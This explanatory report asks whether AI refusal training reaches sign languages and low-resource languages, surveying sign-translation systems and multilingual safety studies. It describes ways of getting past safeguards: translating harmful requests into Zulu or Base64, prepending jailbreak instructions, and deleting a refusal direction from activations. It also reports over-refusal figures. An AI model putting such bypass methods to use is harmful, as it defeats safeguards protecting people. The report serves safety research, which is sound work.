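# Does AI safety training carry over to sign languages and other under-resourced modalities?

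## Why might safety training fail to reach people who sign?

Safety training teaches an AI language model to refuse harmful requests and follow other rules of conduct. Developers do this mostly in writing, and mostly in English. Sign languages are full languages, distinct from English, made of movements of the hands, face and body, and they reach a computer as video. A model that refuses a typed request might not refuse the same request in American Sign Language (ASL), but nobody appears to have published a test of refusal in any sign language. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of input with little training data, including written languages such as Yoruba and Tajik and, to some extent, images, speech and video.

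A modality is the form in which a message reaches or leaves a model, such as text, speech, image or video. A language or modality is under-resourced when it has little data for training or testing, however many people use it. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers but falls near the bottom of the resource scale in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026). A typed request in Yoruba differs from ordinary safety data in language, a spoken request in English differs in modality, and a request in ASL differs in both.

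### Sign languages

The world has more than 200 sign languages, and about 70 million deaf and hard-of-hearing people use them, according to Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026). These languages developed naturally over hundreds of years in the communities that use them (Bragg, Caselli and colleagues, *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets*, 2021). Each has its own vocabulary and grammar. American and British Sign Language, for example, are separate languages, although the hearing people around both speak English.

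No sign language has a written form in everyday use. Inventors have proposed scripts, such as ASLwrite in 2011, but very few signers write with them. A language model can learn some Tajik from what people have typed in Tajik, but the same body of text contains almost nothing in ASL, although it includes plenty about ASL in English.

To ask "Should I ask Ana?", a signer first spells the name with three handshapes, A-N-A. This is called fingerspelling, and signers use it for names and for ideas that have no settled sign. The letters A and N are both closed fists that differ only in thumb position, so a small change of handshape changes the name. The signer then points to a spot at one side, which now stands for Ana, and moves the sign ASK from their own body towards it. The path shows who is asking whom. Sweeping ASK in an arc across several spots would mean asking several people, and repeating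 it towards one spot would mean asking the same person over and over, as Bragg and colleagues describe. The signer keeps their eyebrows raised while signing, which makes the sentence a question. Linguists call such movements of the face, head and body non-manual markers.

Researchers usually write signing down as glosses, which are written labels for signs, typically capitalised words. The glosses for the sentence above would be A-N-A ASK, which could mean either "I asked Ana" or "Ana asked me". *A Case Study of a Deaf Autistic Adolescent’s Affective and Linguistic Expressions* gives a real example, MIDDLE NAME YOU, which means "What is your middle name?" Only a furrowed brow marks it as a question. A transcriber can record the brow by drawing a line over the glosses, as that study does, but the glosses alone leave it out.

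The loss can seriously affect decisions about harm. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2027), in *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, point out that a head shake can negate a sentence even when the hands make no sign for "not". An instruction and a warning against following it may therefore have identical glosses. According to *Discriminant Features and Temporal Structure of Nonmanuals in American Sign Language*, raised eyebrows also mark topics and hypothetical conditions in ASL, so a system has to track how long they stay up and over which signs, as well as detect them.

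A bigger dictionary of glosses would not solve the problem either. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues report that signs with a fixed dictionary form may make up less than 60% of signed discourse. Much of the rest is pointing and depiction. For example, a flat hand can stand for a vehicle, and its path through the air shows the vehicle driving or parking.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. This stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities but no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. In the next stage, preference training, people or another model compare possible answers and mark the better one. A separate "reward model" learns to predict these judgments, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers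 score well. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes the usual next step, red-teaming, in which the company's own testers try to get past the model's safeguards. The company then fixes the weaknesses they find with more training or with filters.

Filters are programs separate from the model. One scans the request and another scans the answer, and either can block the exchange. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes a model-level refusal, where the model declines in words, from a system-level refusal, where a filter returns an error or nothing. The difference matters for signing because a filter built for text can scan signing only if it reaches the filter as text.

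Nearly all safety data is in a few written languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were exclusively in English. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers for *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, looking for safety datasets in other languages. They found datasets covering 111 languages, but only 7.7% of the datasets included any language from the class with virtually no digital data. Their chart of language families has no sign language family. The common test prompts are also typed instructions. Tests in other modalities are newer and far fewer. For example, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests the safety of ten models using sound and video from a wearer's point of view.

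The English bias partly sustains itself. Native speakers are expensive to recruit for such unpleasant work, and it is cheaper to have a language model translate harmful prompts. But Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) observe in *How I Aligned Your Model* that a well-behaved model often refuses to translate them.

Three rates describe the result of all this training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and a low attack success rate says little without it. In tests across 60 languages by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful prompts, but it also turned down 31.8% of the harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B matched the 0.4% and turned down 3.5%. (Both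 over-refusal figures may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.)

Measuring safety by counting refusals can make a confused model look unsafe. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) looks for stock English phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *Safety for Whom?* also counts as a refusal any answer that withholds the dangerous part and suggests something safer, and it treats everything else as unsafe. This is risky in an under-resourced channel, where a model may misunderstand the request and ramble about something else. Such an answer is not a refusal, but it does no harm either. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) label such answers "unclear" in *Jailbroken*, an early analysis of why safety training fails.

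### From video to vectors

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands long. Text is easy to convert because software can cut it into short pieces and look up a vector for each. Pictures and sounds have no such ready-made pieces, so a multimodal model (a language model that also takes in images, sound or video) needs an additional neural network called an encoder. An image encoder typically divides a picture into a grid of patches, computes a vector for each patch, and passes the vectors to the language model in a format it can process alongside words. For sound, the encoder works on short slices of time. Systems treat video as a series of frames, and many skip most of them to save computing.

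The vectors must carry the meaning of the input as well as be readable by the language model. Developers train the combined system on captioned pictures and transcribed recordings, so that a photograph of a dog triggers much the same processing as the word "dog". How well this works for signing depends on the encoder's training data. If signers appeared only in clips with captions like "a woman gestures at the camera", the vectors may carry little more than that description. Skipping frames loses further detail, because a fluent signer fingerspells several letters a second.

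Developers can connect signing to a chatbot in two ways. On the translation route, one model turns the signing into text and a second model answers the text. Google's sign-to-text model, SL2T, lets signers use the Gemini chatbot this way on certain phones, and Google added more phones in December 2026 (Schenck, 2026, *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola*).

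On the direct route, a single multimodal model takes the signing as input and responds to it. The request may never be converted to text, so the model has to rely on its own training to recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

### Three shortages that need not move together

The term "under-resourced" covers three different shortages when applied to signing. The most familiar is a shortage of data for training systems to understand it. Bragg and colleagues estimated that in 2021 a typical dataset for training sign recognition held at most 100,000 signs, compared with about five million words for speech and a billion for writing. Larger datasets have appeared since, and Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list one with 1,467 hours of signed BBC programmes and another with 1,985 hours of Chinese news. However, they warn that broadcasts often show interpreters following a spoken script, whose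 signing can be influenced by the spoken language.

Safety training data for ASL would consist of signed requests, both harmful ones and harmless ones that resemble them, each with a suitable answer. Recordings of interpreted news do not provide this. People who type harmful prompts for training can stay anonymous, but signers would have to be recognisable on camera, because a signer's face carries grammar and cannot simply be blurred out.

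Another possible reason is a gap in testing. Sign languages have translation benchmarks, which measure whether a system understood a signed sentence, but as far as published work shows, they have no refusal benchmarks, which measure what a model does with a harmful request.

A system with plenty of data for understanding sign language but none for safety is riskier than one with neither, which is mostly useless to signers and therefore not much of a danger. Commercial incentives favor the riskier system, because a company can sell better comprehension but has little to show customers for a refusal dataset in ASL.

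### Does refusal follow understanding?

How risky that combination is depends on how refusal generalises, and there are two opposed hypotheses. Wei and colleagues proposed the pessimistic one, which they called "mismatched generalization". Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covered. When a request relies on one of those abilities, the model can follow it without any trained tendency to refuse. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard computer encoding that looks like gibberish to people. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read it during pretraining, but safety training had probably never included it, and GPT-4 complied with requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English. Yong, Menghini and Bach gave the same explanation when they found GPT-4 answering harmful requests in Zulu that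 it refused in English.

On this view, the gap may be wider in larger models, because their abilities extend further while their safety training does not. Developers can close the gap, however, if they work on it. When Yong and colleagues tried Base64 on a later version of GPT-4 in the same year, it worked on 0.19% of prompts, and they suspected that OpenAI had added protection in the meantime.

The optimistic hypothesis is that refusal attaches to the meaning of a request rather than to its wording. If so, a model that understands a signed request will refuse it for the same reason that it refuses the typed one, and nobody needs to teach refusal again in ASL. The best support comes from inside the models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, recorded a model's internal activations (the vectors it computes on the way to an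 answer) for harmful and for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a refusal direction, a direction in the activations that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Scaling r to length one gives r̂, and the researchers could then delete that component from every activation x:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Deleting the English refusal direction stopped models from refusing in the other languages too. Deleting directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more. This suggests that the languages share a mechanism for refusing, since deleting the German direction should otherwise have left Thai refusals intact.

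So the models use the same refusal mechanism across languages, at least those in which they refuse reliably to begin with, but a harmful request in a given language may not trigger it. Meta's unmodified Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. According to Wang and colleagues, such failures occur because, in languages where the models are weaker, harmful and harmless requests produce activations that are too close together, and the refusal signal is faint.

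Ivanova repeated the experiment with a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, and three more languages. Compliance was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction to the activations cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Compliance here means any response other than a refusal, even a muddled one, so it can exceed the attack success rate, which was 16% in Belarusian. Even so, the results fit poorly with the simplest version of the optimistic hypothesis. They fit better with a version in which refusal does follow understanding, but a model needs less understanding of a language to attempt an answer than to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

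Mismatched generalisation is evidently not inevitable. In the 60-language tests, Qwen3.5-27B, a recent model, gave harmful answers about as rarely in translation (0.4%) as in English (0.5%). The rate for Olmo-3.1-32B, a recent open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation. A model may stay safe in translation because its refusals depend on the meaning of a request rather than its language, or because its developers included many languages in the safety data without saying so. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

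A model that understands a channel very well but has had no safety training in it would separate the two explanations. Mismatched generalisation predicts that it will answer harmful requests in that channel, while the hypothesis that refusal attaches to meaning predicts that it will decline them. A multimodal model with fluent ASL and no signed safety data would be close to this case. It would also add a step that none of these text experiments contains, because the encoder would first have to turn the video into vectors that the language model treats like the equivalent words.

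## How well do AI systems understand signing?

SL2T, the specialised translator that Google DeepMind introduced in August 2026, comes closer to fluent ASL than any other product on sale. General multimodal models performed much worse. In a benchmark published the same year, the best of 21 models chose the right meaning for a filmed sign little more than half the time, from only four options. People already use translation to send real signed requests to a chatbot, while giving signing directly to a general model has mostly shown how much the model misses.

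### From the camera to English text

SL2T runs partly on a phone and partly on Google's servers. To use it, a signer adds a sign-to-text button to Gboard, Google's on-screen keyboard, and signs to the front camera with one or both hands, according to *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026).

On the phone, a program called MediaPipe Holistic records the positions of points on the signer's hands, face and body over time. These coordinates are known as pose landmarks. The phone sends only the landmarks to the server, so it can delete the video immediately, which gives the signer some privacy. On the server, SL2T translates the sequence of landmarks into English without first producing glosses, and streams the text back.

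The English text then goes wherever the user would otherwise have typed, such as a search box, a message or a prompt to Gemini. Users can also ask Gemini to carry out tasks this way, so a mistranslation could cause a wrong action as well as a wrong answer.

Landmarks also have a technical advantage. They leave out clothes, skin and background, and Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues report that sign language models often overfit to the look and style of the people in their training data. But the program that finds the landmarks makes mistakes, especially in poor light, when the camera moves or when a sleeve hides part of a hand. If it misplaces a thumb, an A can turn into an N, and SL2T has no picture to check against. Before the release, Android Authority found a message in the app that tells users in poor light to move to a brighter spot.

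Google's team also had to handle problems that don't come up in typing. SL2T should output nothing when the person on camera isn't signing, rather than output a made-up sentence. It should work equally well for the 10% of signers who are left-handed and for people who sign with one hand because the other is holding the phone.

### A score of 70, and what it leaves out

On FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark for translation from ASL to English, SL2T scored 70 BLEURT, which Google DeepMind describes as significantly higher than any previously reported score. The result was "zero-shot", meaning that SL2T had not been trained on the benchmark's own material. BLEURT is a neural network that scores how close a translation is in meaning to a reference translation. Its developers trained it to imitate human ratings, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the sentences were right.

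Google DeepMind's published examples illustrate the quality better. SL2T translated a passage about the Cook Islands almost perfectly, including the names Rarotonga and Aitutaki, which it had to read letter by letter if the signer fingerspelled them. It did worse with a passage about a feathered, warm-blooded "bird of prey" that walked on two legs and had claws like a Velociraptor. It misread one letter of the fingerspelled P-R-E-Y and wrote, "This creature is warm-blooded, eats grey, and is covered in feathers." It also left out the claws because it missed the handshapes the signer used to depict them. Google DeepMind lists rare signs, passive constructions and tense among the remaining sources of error.

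A reader would suspect a mistake in "eats grey" but could miss the omission of the claws, since the English reads well without them. These weaknesses also make it harder to judge whether a request is dangerous, because signers often fingerspell technical terms, and the name of a substance may be the only thing that makes a request dangerous.

Many papers on sign language translation report BLEU, an older score that counts shared words:

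BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. The factor b lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "You should not mix these two cleaning products in a closed room". A system that misses a head shake might leave out "not" and get everything else right. Ignoring punctuation, that translation scores 78 out of 100, although it turns a warning into advice to do the dangerous thing. Another system might write "Never combine this pair of cleaners in a closed room". This keeps the meaning and scores 22. (Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set rather than one sentence, but the same thing happens there.)

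Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that BLEU gives valid paraphrases low scores, a particular problem for sign languages because their word order is flexible, and that it gives no extra weight to errors that change the meaning. BLEURT should score valid paraphrases higher. But an average BLEURT score can still hide a few translations that reverse the meaning among thousands of good ones, and those few matter most for safety. Some researchers now use a language model to grade translations instead. The review warns that such grades are hard to reproduce and may reflect the model's biases.

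### Where people can use it, and for what

SL2T first appeared in August on Pixel 11 phones, in Gboard and Live Transcribe. In Live Transcribe, a Deaf user can sign their side of a conversation instead of typing it. The December expansion covers "select" Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones. Schenck reports that a phone needs Android 17 and Google's Gemini Intelligence features, which limits the list to recent models such as the Galaxy S26 series. Google started with ASL to English and has promised more languages.

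Google DeepMind and its AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, a group of Deaf organisations and specialists, jointly wrote an impact report on the capabilities and limitations of this first release. Glenn (2026) covered the launch under the headline *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*.

The review by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues makes a similar distinction for machine-generated and machine-translated signing in general. Such signing may be suitable for a transport announcement if Deaf experts check the quality, but a medical consultation, legal interview or immigration hearing needs a qualified human interpreter. A chatbot can fall into both categories. Someone who signs a quick question about taking two medicines together is using a keyboard feature for something like a web search, but a wrong answer could put them in hospital.

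### Where the improvement came from

For years the standard test of sign language translation was Phoenix-2014T, a set of German television weather forecasts with 11 hours of video and nine signers. A system could do well on it by learning roughly a thousand signs and what weather forecasts usually say. Later datasets were larger and covered more subjects. The figures below come from the review by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, except the last row, which comes from Google DeepMind.

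| Data | Sign languages | Hours of video | Source of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix-2014T (2018) | German | 11 | television weather forecasts |
| How2Sign (2021) | American | 79 | studio recordings of instructions |
| OpenASL (2022) | American | 288 | web |
| YouTube-ASL (2023) | American | 984 | web |
| YouTube-SL-25 (2024) | 25 | 3,207 | web |
| SL2T's training data (2026) | more than 50 | more than 100,000 | no breakdown given |

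Most of the improvement came from turning to web video. For *YouTube-SL-25*, Tanzer and Zhang (2024) collected signed videos whose captions seemed to match the signing, so each stretch of video came with a rough translation. They called data "the bottleneck" even for ASL, which has far more of it than most sign languages. Captions may run ahead of the signing or leave things out, but they are plentiful and cost almost nothing compared with paying bilingual annotators.

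In *Scaling Sign Language Translation*, Zhang, Tanzer and Firat (2024) trained larger models on this kind of noisy video and ordinary translated text. They also ran the captions through existing translation software, so they could use an ASL video with English captions to train a model to translate ASL into other written languages as well.

SL2T seems to use the same approach on a much larger scale, and Garrett Tanzer, who worked on both 2024 papers, is on its core team. About a quarter of its data is ASL, and those roughly 25,000 hours are about 25 times the size of YouTube-ASL. Google DeepMind found that training on many sign languages together worked better than training on one, presumably because a model can reuse what it learns about pointing or facial grammar. Dropping glosses also helped with scale, since nobody had to label the signs.

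The gains are unlikely to reach all sign languages equally. If Google had split the other 75,000 hours evenly, each remaining language would have about 1,500 hours, but the real split is surely much less even. Well over a hundred sign languages may have no data in SL2T.

### General models and single signs

The direct route depends on what a general model has learned about signing. *CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 21 multimodal models, using Chinese National Sign Language.

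The test uses 6,707 signs from the language's official dictionary and excludes ambiguous entries, such as different words that share the same hand movements. Each sign appears in three questions, one with a written description of the movements, one with the dictionary's illustration and one with a video. The model had to choose the meaning from four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three well-known models and for people.

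| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 89.6 | 84.8 | 69.0 | 96.9 |
| Illustration | 67.0 | 61.1 | 39.1 | 97.4 |
| Video, 2 frames a second | 53.4 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 97.4 |
| Video, 10 frames a second | 56.7 | 48.4 | 28.4 | 97.4 |

Some of GPT-5's 56.7% on video must be lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the signs and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy a is k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to:

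k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, GPT-5 recognises about 42% of signs on video and 86% from written descriptions. The estimate is rough because a model that partly recognises a sign can rule out some of the options. GPT-4o recognises under 10% on either kind of video. Most of the open models in the test scored within ten points of chance.

The high scores on written descriptions are weaker evidence of understanding signing than they seem, because some descriptions state the sign's meaning. The dictionary's entry for carbon dioxide, for example, describes handshapes for C, O and 2 and explains that they stand for the chemical formula of carbon dioxide. A model can interpret a description like that without knowing anything about signing.

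Skipped frames seem to explain only a small part of why video is so much harder. Going from 2 to 10 frames a second gave GPT-5 about three more points and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost none. GPT-5 also did better with a single still illustration than with video of the whole movement, perhaps because the artist had already picked out the details that matter.

Extra reasoning didn't close the gap either. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about five points on video when it reasoned before answering, but still got fewer than half the questions right. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus gained less than two points at 2 frames a second and lost half a point at 10. These results suggest that the models were not picking up enough from the video. If the encoder's vectors contain little information about finger movements, extra reasoning cannot recover it.

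A few scores were far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. InternVL-3.5-2B, a small model, scored 58.7% from written descriptions but only about 4% on video, probably because it failed to return a valid option. Zhao and colleagues found that the models varied widely in how reliably they followed instructions. A low score on this kind of test can therefore reflect a failure to understand the sign, a failure to answer the question as asked, or both.

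GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced both. Current models probably do better.

### From signs to sentences

Even a perfect score on CNSL-bench would not show that a model could follow a conversation. Zhao and colleagues used multiple choice precisely because current models were "highly unreliable" when they had to say what a sign meant without a list. They also drew the wrong options at random. To choose "lightning rod" over three unrelated words, a model may need to catch only one part of the sign, in which the signer traces a jagged shape above an upright finger. (Wrong options with similar meanings made the test only slightly harder.)

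Signed sentences are harder for a system to understand than individual signs. Signers don't pause between signs, and their hands start moving towards the next sign before finishing the current one, so the system has to work out where each sign begins and ends. It also has to tell whether a movement is part of a sign or conveys grammar, such as who is asking whom.

Longer conversations are even harder. A signer who has assigned Ana a spot on their left may point back to it several minutes later to refer to her. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that current translation methods work with short stretches of video, because video takes so much memory. By the time the signer points, the system may no longer have any record that the spot refers to Ana.

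Sentences provide context that single signs do not. If a model recognised 42% of signs and each success were independent of the others, it would get all six signs of a short sentence right about once in 180 attempts. Real performance would be better, because a model that catches four of the six can often guess the rest from context, as people do in a noisy room. Language models are very good at this kind of guessing, but it also leads them to write fluent sentences that the signer never signed.

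So single-sign accuracy is a poor predictor of sentence accuracy in both directions. These results also don't allow a fair comparison between GPT-5 and SL2T, because GPT-5 was tested on vocabulary in Chinese National Sign Language, while SL2T translated whole ASL sentences. A fair comparison would give both systems the same signed requests and check what each understood.

### Can an AI system sign back?

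A Deaf person who signs a question to Gemini through SL2T gets the answer in English. Google DeepMind lists sign language generation as future work, but other groups are already building systems that translate both to and from sign languages.

*SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) converts signing into codes that a language model can read and write. It describes each frame with 230 numbers, most of which are the three-dimensional positions of 72 joints. A separate network then compresses every four frames into three codes. Each hand gets one code from a list of 256, and the body and face together get one from a list of 128. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, learns to translate between the codes and text in both directions, and a decoder turns the codes back into a moving figure.

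This design gives the hands most of the detail. The torso, arms, head tilt and eyebrows together get one choice out of 128, which seems limited given how much sign languages express with the face.

SignGPT's best version scored 16.8 BLEU on How2Sign, ahead of 14.9 for the strongest earlier system in the comparison. On the weather forecasts it scored 23.6, just behind the best score of 24.0. These results can't be used to compare SignGPT with SL2T, because Google DeepMind tested SL2T on different sentences and used a different metric.

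Li and colleagues also built a system that answers signed questions in signing. SignGPT translated each question into English, an unmodified Llama model wrote a one-sentence reply, and SignGPT turned the reply into signing. They ran 1,000 questions through it. For comparison, they did the same with MotionGPT, a model of general human movement that they had retrained on signing.

| Stage of the exchange | SignGPT | MotionGPT |
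|---|---|---|
| Translation of the question (BLEU) | 21.8 | 10.3 |
| Reply judged against the translated question | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| Signed reply, translated back and judged against the original question | 0.236 | 0.089 |

The scores in the last two rows come from an automatic judge trained on people's preferences among conversational replies. MotionGPT's translations scored less than half as high as SignGPT's on BLEU, but the judge rated the replies to them almost as suitable. Llama was giving sensible answers to mistranslated questions, which would have been hard to spot in a log of the English text alone. Mistranslation can also affect refusals, because a text model on the translation route can refuse only the request that the translator passes to it.

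The bottom row shows how errors accumulate over the whole chain, but it probably overstates them. Li and colleagues read the signed replies using another copy of SignGPT, trained only to translate, and that copy will have introduced some of the errors.

Generated signing is hard to evaluate in general. Many studies measure how far the generated figure's joints are from a real signer's, after allowing for differences in speed. On How2Sign, SignGPT's average distance was about half of MotionGPT's. But two people can sign the same sentence correctly with quite different movements, and a misplaced thumb can change a letter while barely changing the average distance. Another method, which Li and colleagues used, is to translate the signing back into text. According to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, this may reward signing that a machine can read but a person would find unnatural, and it cannot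 assess facial grammar.

Deaf viewers can catch these faults, but rating takes a lot of their time. For the 1,000 exchanges, Li and colleagues recruited 12 Deaf ASL signers, who gave 12,000 ratings over a month. The raters scored smoothness and appropriateness separately, because a figure can move smoothly without answering the question.

Methods are still changing quickly. *SignFLIP* (2026) also uses one model for both directions, but it first predicts how long the signed sentence should last and then produces all the poses at once. In *Towards AI-Driven Sign Language Generation with Non-Manual Markers*, Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues focus on the face and body because existing systems often fail their users by translating grammar poorly.

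Companies already sell generated signing. Signapse's *AI Sign Language Translator* turns English into ASL or British Sign Language for websites, broadcasts and live events, and the company now has a chat product that turns typed messages into signing. Buyers who don't sign can't easily check the result, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether generated signing is comprehensible.

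## Does refusal carry over to languages with little training data?

In 2023, people could get GPT-4 to answer many harmful requests by putting them through Google Translate first. Translation alone seldom works on newer models, although researchers have tested those models in only a small share of the world's languages. These tests, all of which use typed text, are the largest body of evidence on how models respond in languages that their safety training barely covered.

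### Translated requests to GPT-4

In the best-known early test, Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into each of twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. They then translated its answers back into English and read them. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer engaged with the request, and labelled nonsense and ambiguous answers "unclear".

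The table gives their results for English and the four low-resource languages, as percentages. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the unclear answers.

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear | Harmful share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 76 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 49 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86 |
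| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 47 |

GPT-4 hardly ever refused harmful requests in Hmong. Its attack success rate was lower in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic because it mostly failed to give a usable answer, and 86% of its clear answers in Hmong were harmful. In Hmong and Guarani, GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English. Elsewhere it misread words, for instance taking a computer "script" for the script of a play.

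The study is famous for a higher figure, 79%, which is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four languages. An attacker who tries four languages gets four chances, so it isn't fair to compare this with a single try in English. If success in each language had been independent of the others, the combined rate would have been:

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) = 0.84

The real figure is only a little lower, so GPT-4's lapses were spread over most of the requests rather than concentrated on a few badly guarded ones. Combining four high-resource languages in the same way gave 11%, and combining four mid-resource languages gave 22%.

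Google's translations might have caused some of these failures by garbling the requests. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) largely ruled this out. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages for the paper's MultiJail dataset. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of the human translations and 11.2% of Google's.

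One study sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, with high-resource languages above 1% and low-resource languages below 0.1%. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English, 3.6% in the high-resource languages, 4.1% in the middle group and 10.2% in the low-resource group. *All Languages Matter* (2023) also found that all four models it tested were less safe in every other language than in English.

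A rate of 10% is far below the 53% for Zulu, even though both groups tested the same version of GPT-4. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of languages. Where the studies overlap, they roughly agree on Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%) and Arabic (3.7% and 3.5%), but less well on Thai (10.4% and 5.1%). The studies also classify languages differently, with Bengali counted as low-resource in MultiJail and mid-resource in the AdvBench study. The amount of web text in a language is only a rough guide to safety, because ChatGPT did better in Swahili (7.9%) and Javanese (8.6%) than in Thai (18.1%), which has more web text.

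Poor understanding sometimes made the models safer. Deng and colleagues repeated their test with a jailbreak instruction, which is text written to make a model break its rules, in front of every prompt. With the instruction in English and the prompt in another language, ChatGPT's unsafe rate averaged 81%. When they translated the instruction as well, the average fell to 59%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages, presumably because ChatGPT could no longer understand the instruction well enough to obey it. Without the jailbreak instruction, Meta's Llama 2 chat model gave unsafe answers to only 1.3% of Bengali prompts, but 41% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

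### When the gap appears

A model might already be more dangerous in Hausa than in French before safety training, or safety training might create the difference. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B before and after safety training in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The paper's harmful rate, like the last column of the table above, leaves out irrelevant answers.

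| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages (%) | Low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |
| Trained on example answers in all ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |

Before safety training there was almost no gap. Safety training opened one because it helped much more in some languages than in others.

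Even if Meta's safety data was mostly in English, that can't fully explain the gap. Shen and colleagues trained their own versions on balanced data, with the same examples translated into every language, and still found a gap of 12 or 13 points. Training only on a high-resource language such as English helped in the high-resource languages, including ones that were not in the data, but training only on a low-resource language didn't help even in that language.

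The reward model had the same problem. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in the others, which is no better than chance. Reinforcement learning in Hausa or Igbo therefore rewarded answers more or less at random.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which the model saw too little of these languages to learn anything from safety examples in them. This is plausible, but their direct test of it is weak. They applied the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on many languages. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change. Another possible cause is the training data, since a fairly small translation model produced the Hausa and Igbo examples and may have garbled some of them.

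A more capable model gained more from less training data. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 example exchanges in English, some pairing unsafe requests with suitable answers, and translate them into nine languages. After training on the resulting 500 examples, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate across the nine languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. This fits the idea that safety training works in languages a model already understands. In a small check, however, accuracy on two tests of general ability fell from 47% to 41% when unsafe requests made up 30% of the examples, and to 35% when they made up all of them.

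The metric matters a great deal here. Meta's chat version gave relevant answers to about 91% of requests in the high-resource languages and only 37% in the low-resource ones. If irrelevant answers count as failed attacks, the attack success rates come to roughly:

- high-resource: 0.356 × 0.908 = 32%
- low-resource: 0.570 × 0.368 = 21%

On this measure, the model looks safer in Hausa than in French. Absolute rates also vary between studies. Deng and colleagues, who used different prompts and a different grading scheme, found an unsafe rate of about 2% for Llama 2's chat model in high-resource languages. Comparisons within a study are much more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

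### Newer models

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. All seven are considerably older than the study, which is from May 2026.

Single translated requests rarely drew harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time in any language (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.089). The researchers used only the 47 MultiJail prompts that machine translation preserved best, so a single answer changes a model's rate by about two percentage points, and the test could easily miss a modest gap.

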